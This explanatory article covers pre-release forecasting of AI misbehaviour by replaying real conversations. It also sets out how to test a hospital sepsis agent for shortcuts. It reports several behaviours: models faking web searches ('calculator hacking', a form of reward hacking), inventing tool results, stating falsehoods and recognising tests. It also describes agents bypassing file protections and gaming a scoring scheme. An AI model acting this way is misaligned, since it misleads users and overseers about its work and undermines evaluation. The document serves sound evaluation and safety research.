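Williams and colleagues write *X* → *Y* for replies by the candidate model *X* to conversations from the current model *Y*. They use *r*<sub>c</sub>(*X* → *Y*), the rate of a misbehaviour *c* in those replies, to forecast *r*<sub>c</sub>(*X*), the rate after *X* is released.

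The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files, such as one in which a user uploads a laboratory report and asks what it means.

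OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company piloted the method before releasing the model. OpenAI used it mainly to check for large increases in misbehaviour, and warned that traffic changes over time and that real contexts are hard to reconstruct.

### Whether models recognise a replay

Replayed conversations look much less like tests than constructed ones. Williams and colleagues showed separate copies of GPT-5.2 a conversation or test run and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to check the model's original reasoning for metagaming and remarks about alignment tests.

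| Source | Classified as a test when asked | Remarks about an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

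The classifications mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". GPT-5.2 could identify the tests when asked, but this doesn't show that it was reasoning about being tested during the task. On the reward hacking tests, for example, its output stated that it was in an alignment test in only 1.2% of runs.

The replay in this comparison was easy because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. A new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that those replies are not in its own style.

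### How accurate the forecasts were

The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a misbehaviour really occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

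| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

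Williams and colleagues also checked whether the method predicted if the real rate of violations would rise or fall from one model to the next. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where they produced no violations from any model and so could not predict a direction. The gap was narrower across all 27 changes, with deployment simulation correct in 20 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

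The simpler method of assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 gave forecasts that were, on average, about as good as the simulation's. The simulation was more useful for large changes, where it had the smaller error for 8 of 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Large changes matter most for a decision about release, but nobody knows beforehand which changes will be large.

Williams and colleagues registered some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later corrected two errors that had favoured their method. After the corrections, the method's advantage over the difficult prompts was still statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), but they do not treat it as confirmed because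 they made the corrections after seeing the results.

OpenAI does not expect replaying conversations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. With about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds only if they occurred at a rate above about one in 35,000. They also had to assume that their audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times.

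### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. A user could believe the model had looked up its answer when it had only done a calculation. This was the most frequent misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in any of the four models.

OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1, and the behaviour was discovered in real use. Williams and colleagues later replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, audited the new replies and found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. The researchers consider this only limited evidence that the audit works, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour and they ran the audit after the behaviour had been discovered.

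Narrower tests can miss such behaviour even when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. A test without a browsing tool cannot show behaviour that depends on one, and a test written for known faults has no grader for an unknown one. The replay could reveal the behaviour because ordinary questions prompted it and the tool was available, even if the old replies contained no examples of it.

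OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, which implies that training rewarded it. Training may have rewarded calls to the search tool even when the model didn't search for anything. The GPT-5.4 system card lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model may also have had an incentive to avoid citations. Both explanations are inferences from the behaviour and its label, because OpenAI's account of the method doesn't identify the reward.

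The next model, GPT-5.2, seemed to be an improvement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives its rate of deception in real traffic as 1.6%, significantly lower than GPT-5.1's. This measure covers reward hacking as well as lying about tools. But calculator hacking rose again in GPT-5.4. The simulation method, which could have caught the behaviour in an earlier model, had forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

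To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any remaining difference from real use must then come mainly from the simulated conditions and not from a change in what users ask. This splits the error of a forecast into two factors:

$$\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X)} = \frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X \to X)} \times \frac{r_c(X \to X)}{r_c(X)}$$

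The first factor on the right reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects the simulated conditions. The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If those conditions had been perfect, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues mainly blame software that generated replies differently from the real product, a fault they have since fixed.

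### Simulated tool responses

Agents are harder to replay than chat models because each step depends on what their tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or edit files, websites and databases, which may have changed since the original session. An unreleased model connected to the live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict, so testers have another language model invent the tools' responses. An invented response may contradict an earlier one and show the agent that it is being tested, or it may leave out a file that would have led the agent to misbehave.

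Williams and colleagues studied this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4. They gave the simulator four kinds of context:

- the original session, so that a repeated call could return the same result, including errors such as a service being down
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of calls and responses from other sessions
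- read-only access to network services.

A judge then saw the real and the simulated ending of a session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra context, the judge wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of extra context, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rates of misaligned behaviour in replayed GPT-5.4 sessions were also close to those in the real sessions.

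GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so a different judge might notice flaws that it missed. The original session also helps the simulator less when the new model acts differently from the old one, as it often will when it misbehaves. If the old agent never opened a colleague's password file, the session has no record of the file's contents, and the simulator has to find them in the copied code or make them up.

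For an agent that works with medical records, the equivalent of the copied code would be a copy of the patient's record as it stood at the time of the original conversation. Replaying an old admission against today's database would let the agent see discharge codes that were entered later.

### Replays with public conversations

Outsiders cannot see a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll, who both worked on the main study, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five newer models and compared the results with OpenAI's real rates.

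The forecasts were more accurate than the age of the data would suggest. In the main study, which used three of these models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing on WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

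Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, which makes it harder for a grader to tell a lie from a mistake. In the main study, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, errors increased most, to about three times as large, in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

WildChat is much less useful for testing agents. Six of the tracked categories relate most closely to tool use, such as inventing tool results or claiming to work in the background, and errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

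Public data allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that builds synthetic alignment tests, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is some evidence that synthetic tests work, at least for ranking models. But Sheahan and Carroll caution that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, rather than the rare, serious misbehaviour that Petri is meant to find. GPT-5.4 may also judge other OpenAI models leniently.

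For agents, Lim and Neo's continuations of public coding sessions are a closer substitute. None of the three models they tested stated outright that it was in a test in any of 900 runs, and only five runs contained a remark expressing doubt. Lim and Neo steered every session towards a temptation, so their method can't be used to forecast how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but it can show how a model responds to a rule. When they added a written ban on bypassing file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them entirely, while Kimi K3 sometimes continued.

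## Designing tests before deployment

Every kind of test misses some shortcuts, so developers who want to find them before full release need to run several kinds. They can begin with invented patients, move on to past records and then live ones, and finish with a gradual release.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent that reads each inpatient's record every hour and alerts the nurse in charge to sepsis that staff haven't noticed. The hospital tells it to judge from the patient's condition and ignore orders doctors have already placed. The agent also fills in a sepsis-screening form for each patient. The hospital scores it on how many sepsis cases it flags and how many forms it completes. The agent could raise its score in unintended ways, by flagging patients who already have a blood culture order or by marking forms "negative" without reading the record.

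### List the fields, times and actions

The developers first list every field the agent will be able to read, when the records system stores each one, and every action the agent can take. They then compare this list with the synthetic records.

| In use | In the invented records |
|---|---|
| Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis | No orders |
| Laboratory results arrive hours after staff take the sample | Results appear at once |
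| Codes from the current stay arrive after discharge | One undated list of codes |
| Nurses write some notes at the end of a shift | No notes |
| The agent can complete a form without opening the record | No form |

Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the prediction time in advance and asking clinicians and data specialists what each timestamp means. They also want published studies to include a short "variable availability statement" listing the source and assumed timing of each class of variable. A hospital could ask a vendor for the same statement.

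A timestamp doesn't show why an entry exists. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) recommend tracing whether each important input came from routine monitoring, a fixed protocol or a clinician's suspicion. Deleting clinicians' orders from the data is not enough, because suspicion can also prompt extra measurements, such as blood pressure readings. They cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity performed almost as well as published models that used the full record.

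The list should also include patients the test will leave out. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's revised sepsis model, they followed the company's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A hospital that wants early warnings would need to test those patients separately.

The developers can't list a field or permission they don't know about. They can reduce this problem by exporting the list from the database and the agent's account settings instead of writing it from memory.

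### Plant shortcuts in matched records

Next, the developers add the missing shortcuts to the synthetic records. An analyst with access to the real data measures how strong each shortcut should be. For example, the analyst might find that doctors order cultures for 80% of patients with sepsis and 5% of other patients. Only these percentages need to leave the secure environment.

The developers write records for 3,000 patients with a culture order and pair each record with a copy that omits only the order. By the detection formula given earlier, the test needs about 3,000 relevant cases for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one such case in 1,000. If reviewers recognise only 80% of instances, it needs about 3,750.

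Three thousand hourly readings from 100 patients would not be enough, because readings from the same patient resemble one another. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the total number of readings, *m* is the number per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 readings per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 readings are worth about 190 independent ones.

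If the agent flags a patient but not the twin, the order may have caused the alert, but language models also vary from run to run. *ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on the same questions about real records, and the model's answers were identical in all five runs for only 71% of the questions. The developers should therefore run some unchanged records twice to learn how many alerts differ by chance.

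Testers can plant faults in real records too. The 2025 study *Clinical Agents Don’t Care* used emergency department records from MIMIC-IV to test whether agents notice that a visit belongs to the wrong patient. Each agent received ten visits by one patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes from the visit headers into the patient's record. It could write "UNKNOWN" if uncertain, or abstain. The researchers ran a clean version and three versions with one altered visit each, in which they replaced the whole header with another patient's, changed one digit of the record number, or changed the age.

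Across 1.2 million tool calls, most of the six models rarely abstained. GPT-4.1 marked the swapped header as unknown in 17.4% of runs but never caught the subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of the swaps and under 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out some answers in 12.6% of cases.

The agents that copied the codes completed the literal task but put one patient's diagnoses in another's chart. This resembles specification gaming, but nothing suggests that copying the wrong codes earned them a higher score, and they may not have compared the headers. These models are too old to show how often current agents make the mistake. The test design is still useful because the clean and tampered versions differ in only one detail.

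Developers can plant shortcuts in a test to check whether an agent takes them, but this covers only the shortcuts they thought of, at the strength they chose, and doesn't measure how often those shortcuts occur on the ward.

### Replay past records as they stood

The developers then give the agent real past admissions, hour by hour, in a secure environment. At each hour, the agent may see only what the records system had stored by then. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using storage time because many other timestamps record when something happened, which can be well before anyone could read about it.

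Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, built software that replays patient records and shows an agent only the information available at the time being replayed. If a nurse draws blood at 2 a.m. and the result reaches the record at 5 a.m., an agent replaying 3 a.m. can't see the result. In a public sample of 100 MIMIC-IV patients, 71% of timed events became available later than they happened.

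To measure the effect on predictions, the researchers predicted, six hours after admission, which of 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients would die by the day after discharge. They trained one model on records that followed the rule and another on records in which they had moved every diagnosis from the stay back to the time of admission, as a careless conversion of the database might do.

| Diagnoses in training records | Diagnoses in test records | AUROC | AUPRC |
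|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated | Backdated | 0.965 | 0.654 |
| Backdated | As available at the time | 0.642 | 0.071 |
| As available at the time | As available at the time | 0.829 | 0.222 |

The model trained with backdated diagnoses scored very well, but when the researchers tested it on records as they stood at six hours, it did much worse than the model trained without the leak. The leak had therefore also kept it from learning to use the legitimate data. Most of the inflation in its score came from the diagnoses. A model trained with a filter on event time alone came within 0.012 of the model trained with the full rule, so delays in laboratory results mattered little for predicting death. They could matter more for a sepsis alert, where a few hours make a difference.

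An agent that can search the whole database needs stricter rules than a model with fixed inputs. Wu and colleagues build a separate view of the record for each question and restrict every search tool to it. They treat diagnosis codes as unavailable until 24 hours after discharge. They also hide individual fields, because a patient's admission row later gains a discharge time and a flag for death in hospital.

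Discharge summaries revealed the answers in two existing benchmarks that selected records by event time. In one case, at 17:47, the agent had to predict diagnoses. The benchmark included a summary naming the diagnosis, a flare of Crohn's disease, because its nominal time was midnight that morning. The hospital did not store that summary until 18:19. In the other case, at 16:18, the agent had to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The patient died at 21:56, but the input already contained a summary recording the death.

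Showing an agent the whole record also affects how it justifies its decisions. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, when agents saw complete records, 28% of the faults judges found were claims that the evidence at the time did not support, compared with 15% when agents saw records step by step.

The replay software can contain mistakes of its own, so Yang, Wang and colleagues tested their checks by injecting 28 faults into their pipeline. The full set of checks found all 28. Without the checks that compare the output with the source data and configuration, it found 13. A provenance check like the one by Bao and colleagues can also catch computed features that draw on later fields.

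If one patient in eight has a culture order, the developers of the sepsis agent need about 24,000 past stays to get 3,000 in which the agent could use the shortcut. Replaying those stays can show whether the agent uses it amid real notes and delays, but not what happens after an alert, because the records contain only what staff did without one.

Some hospitals don't have timestamps showing when data became available, so the software had to assume that an event was available as soon as it happened. It did this for 11.3% of timed events in MIMIC-IV, 51.0% in a dataset from Johns Hopkins and 99.8% in one from the University of Colorado. It doesn't track later revisions either, so a corrected value may appear at a time before the correction was made.

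### Hide suspect fields and measure the change

A replay may show that the agent flags many patients who have culture orders, but not why. To find out, the developers can hide the orders and run the same admissions again. Suppose the agent flags 180 of 300 patients with sepsis when it can see the orders and 100 when it can't, a loss of 80 alerts. If a rerun with the orders visible loses only about 10, most of the other 70 probably depended on the orders, which the agent was supposed to ignore.

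Test designers have to hide related entries together. If they remove only the order, the agent can still see the culture result, the antibiotics or a note that mentions possible sepsis. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that notes may describe a planned action before anyone formally carries it out. Filtering by timestamp and deleting obvious words therefore leaves indirect clues.

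For models with fixed inputs, developers can instead shuffle the culture orders among patients, which keeps the total number of orders but breaks their link with sepsis. This works less well for an agent because it creates contradictory records, such as a culture result for a patient who never had a culture. With either method, the score may fall because the field contained legitimate information. Yang, Jiao and colleagues warn that one such experiment cannot establish how much of a model's performance comes from clinicians' judgement.

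Images have no column to hide. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, instead examine embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts each image. Their software looks for

$$I(E;A\mid Y) > 0$$

where *E* is the embedding, *A* is an attribute such as the patient's sex and *Y* is the diagnosis. The expression means that the embedding reveals the attribute even among patients with the same diagnosis. The software combines over 20 detection methods, and the researchers tested 12 of them on synthetic embeddings with planted shortcuts. To plant one, they shifted a few of the numbers apart between two groups of patients by a known amount.

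Only the control, which had no shortcut, showed that three of the 12 methods were unreliable, because they still reported a shortcut every time. Five methods flagged a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, seven or eight flagged 0.5, and eight flagged anything from 0.8 upwards. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms but would miss the difference of 0.2.

The researchers left out the three unreliable methods when they tested real chest X-rays from two American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Three to five of the remaining ten methods detected the patient's sex in CheXpert, and two or three did so in MIMIC-CXR. Simple classifiers trained on the embeddings, a common check, detected sex but not race, though some other methods flagged race. An embedding can contain an attribute that the final diagnosis never uses, so a detection justifies investigation but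 doesn't prove a shortcut. The software also needs a label for each attribute it tests, so it can't find a scanner's marks if nobody recorded which scanner took each image.

### Hold out whole hospitals and later periods

If developers split one hospital's patients at random, the training and test sets both reflect that hospital's practices. Testing on hospitals kept entirely out of training reveals shortcuts that depend on local practices, such as a form that only one emergency department uses.

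Local conditions varied widely across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The original Epic model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, so a developer who tested it at only one could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one they chose.

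A few hospitals are a small sample, however many patients they treat. If one hospital in ten has a habit that misleads the agent, the developers would need to test the agent at 29 randomly chosen hospitals for a 95% chance of including at least one with that habit, and testing at four would give only a 34% chance.

Testing on later admissions can reveal shortcuts that stop working when staff change their routines, but it will not reveal a leak that is always present. Ramadan and colleagues divided their data by admission date, and the discharge codes still predicted death almost perfectly in the test set. Testing on held-out hospitals has the same weakness, because every American hospital finalises its codes after discharge.

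### Run a silent trial

In a silent trial, the agent reads live records at the hospital, but staff can't see its output. Its version stays fixed. The developers need to redirect its messages and forms to a log, which makes this part of the trial a simulation. An agent that messages a nurse may behave differently when nobody replies.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a silent trial exposed a model's failure at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for an obstruction. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In the silent trial, on 523 kidney scans from 150 new patients, its AUROC was 0.50, and it classed every kidney as obstructed.

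The team suspected the balance between left and right kidneys, and also the patients' ages, because the new patients were younger. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51, and setting either to zero raised it to no more than 0.57. The main cause was the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the image-only model's AUROC to 0.84. After retraining with the new data, the model scored 0.92 in a second silent trial.

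The model depended on file format, but no test within the original dataset could have revealed this because all the images were JPEGs. Format was probably not a shortcut, since it could not have helped to separate sick kidneys from healthy ones in that dataset. The two failed guesses also show that removing suspect features is not enough when developers suspect the wrong ones.

Silent trials can also uncover mistakes in how researchers chose their patients. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a live records system, gives the example of a study that excluded patients for reasons known only after the prediction. On live data, the model has to score those patients too.

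*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that qualified. Most reported technical scores such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the outputs against what had happened to patients at the site. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial that did use actual outcomes. It predicted the length of 1,052 admissions to Great Ormond Street Hospital in London over six months.

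For the sepsis agent, 9,200 encounters would include about 300 cases of sepsis at the 3.3% rate in Wong and colleagues' data. If the agent catches 60% of them, the margin of error on that figure is about 5.5 percentage points. To observe 3,000 patients with culture orders, the hospital again needs about 24,000 encounters. The University of Michigan recorded 32,642 in four months, so a centre of that size would take about three months.

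The hospital should also measure when the alerts arrive. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined the original Epic alert in 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes before sepsis. To check whether the agent is just following clinicians, the hospital can count only the alerts that came before the first relevant order, as Kamran and colleagues did.

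A silent trial hides the system's output from staff, so it can't show how they will respond to it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from Kenyan clinics where clinicians could see a language model's advice. Physicians judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. A silent trial would have revealed the 115 harmful recommendations, but not how many would end up in the notes once clinicians could see them.

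### Release in stages, with a rule for stopping

The hospital might turn on the alerts in one ward, then in several, and only later let the agent complete forms. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes that each step have acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, and a procedure for returning to the previous step. A successful silent trial would not by itself justify turning the system on.

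*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, released a language-model assistant to one group of clinicians while running it silently for another. Penda could then compare similar situations with and without a visible alert. Its staff also watched clinicians at work and found that slow computer systems were delaying the advice, a problem that earlier testing had missed.

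The sepsis hospital needs to decide before deployment what would make it suspend the agent. It could do so after any breach that causes serious harm. For minor breaches, such as completing a form without opening the record, suppose the hospital would tolerate one in 1,000 forms and decides to suspend the agent if it finds three in the first 500. An agent that breaches at the tolerated rate would reach three by chance 1.4% of the time, while one that breaches on 1% of forms would do so 88% of the time. This requires someone to check all 500 forms against the access log.

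When the underlying language model is updated, the agent should repeat the earlier stages, since a more capable model may find shortcuts that the old one missed. When the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study switched to Epic's revised model, the old model kept scoring patients silently, so the two could be compared on the same patients. Before an update, a hospital could do the reverse by running the new agent silently beside the old one.

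Hospitals have few examples to follow. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and plans for retiring a model, but little direct evidence of how organisations handle these matters in routine practice.

### What current rules and guidance ask for

The main rules and guidelines call for representative data, independent test sets and monitoring. None explicitly requires developers to check whether their test data lack shortcuts that the system will encounter in use.

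In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the US FDA asks manufacturers to describe their data, validate performance on independent data that represent the intended patients, and explain how they will monitor the device. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also ask developers, in their 2021 principles for good machine learning practice, to consider whether training and test data share patients, sites or methods of collection. This check could expose a shortcut tied to one hospital. The FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models covers simulations based on physics or known mechanisms, so it does not set a standard for synthetic patient records from a generator fitted to data.

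The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Article 10 requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting of use, and requires developers to identify gaps that would prevent compliance. A missing culture order could count as such a gap, but the Act doesn't mention shortcuts. As adopted in 2024, Article 60 also allows testing in real-world conditions for certain high-risk uses, with an approved plan and, in general, informed consent. Medical devices have their own rules for clinical investigations. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

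The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, has used its AI Airlock programme since 2024 to explore regulatory problems with real products. Health organisations in England prepare a safety case when they introduce such software. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a hospital ran an AI system silently to evaluate it and used the results in the safety case.

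Two research guidelines address timing more directly. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting prediction models, has authors report how and when they measured each input. PROBAST+AI, a 2025 tool for judging the quality of such studies, has reviewers check whether the inputs would be available when someone uses the model. Following either guideline honestly would expose the discharge-code leak. It would not reveal the flaw in a test on invented patients who had no codes, because every input in that test is available on time.

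No formal guidelines for silent trials existed when the scoping review appeared. Melissa McCradden leads an international project to write them and wants silent trials to be a mandatory part of adopting medical AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

### Objections to testing on real records

Patients may object to an experimental agent reading their records without their consent. Ethics boards have accepted this for simpler systems. The review boards for Wong and colleagues' study waived consent because the research posed minimal risk, and no patient data moved between the four health systems. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that silent evaluations in the United States typically qualify for expedited ethics review, though the board must also decide whether the system is a medical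 device. A waiver for a model that produces a number does not obviously extend to an agent that can copy text into messages or send it to an outside company's server. The hospital can reduce the risk of such leaks by running the agent on its own machines and blocking outside connections, but patients still have a reasonable claim to know about the trial.

Cost is a stronger objection for small hospitals, but some of the software is reusable. Yang, Wang and colleagues have released theirs for free, and it converted the records of 364,673 MIMIC-IV patients in about eight hours on one large machine. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool for silent trials in pathology, which three institutions have used to test a model that predicts a genetic mutation from microscope slides. The tool finds new cases, submits them to the model and records failures. Each institution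 still had to connect it to its own systems, and staff have to check the results. Small hospitals could share a test environment, though each would need a short silent trial to catch local problems such as the file format problem in Toronto.

Testing on live systems can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, because an agent under test might place a real order or change a real form. The hospital should remove the agent's write permission, since the agent might disobey an instruction not to write. Someone should then try to write from the agent's account and confirm that the attempt fails, because the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 began with test systems connected to the internet by mistake. The silent trial should come after the planted-shortcut and replay tests, which can expose a reckless agent before it reaches a live system.

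Planted shortcuts may look artificial, and an agent that recognises a test may avoid them. Changing one detail in a real record, as the identity-error study did, leaves fewer signs of a test than inventing a whole patient record. Developers can also rely on shortcuts already in the records, such as real culture orders, instead of planting any. Replaying past admissions avoids artificial details in this way, much as deployment simulation does for chat models.

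Tests with planted shortcuts can miss the ones nobody thought to plant. Held-out hospitals and silent trials can expose some of these through an unexplained fall in performance, but a shortcut that works everywhere causes no fall. To find that kind, clinicians could read a random sample of the agent's alerts alongside its tool calls and check what each alert was based on. If a shortcut were behind one alert in 1,000, they would need to read about 3,000 alerts to find it, even if they always recognised it. At five minutes per alert, that would take 250 hours.
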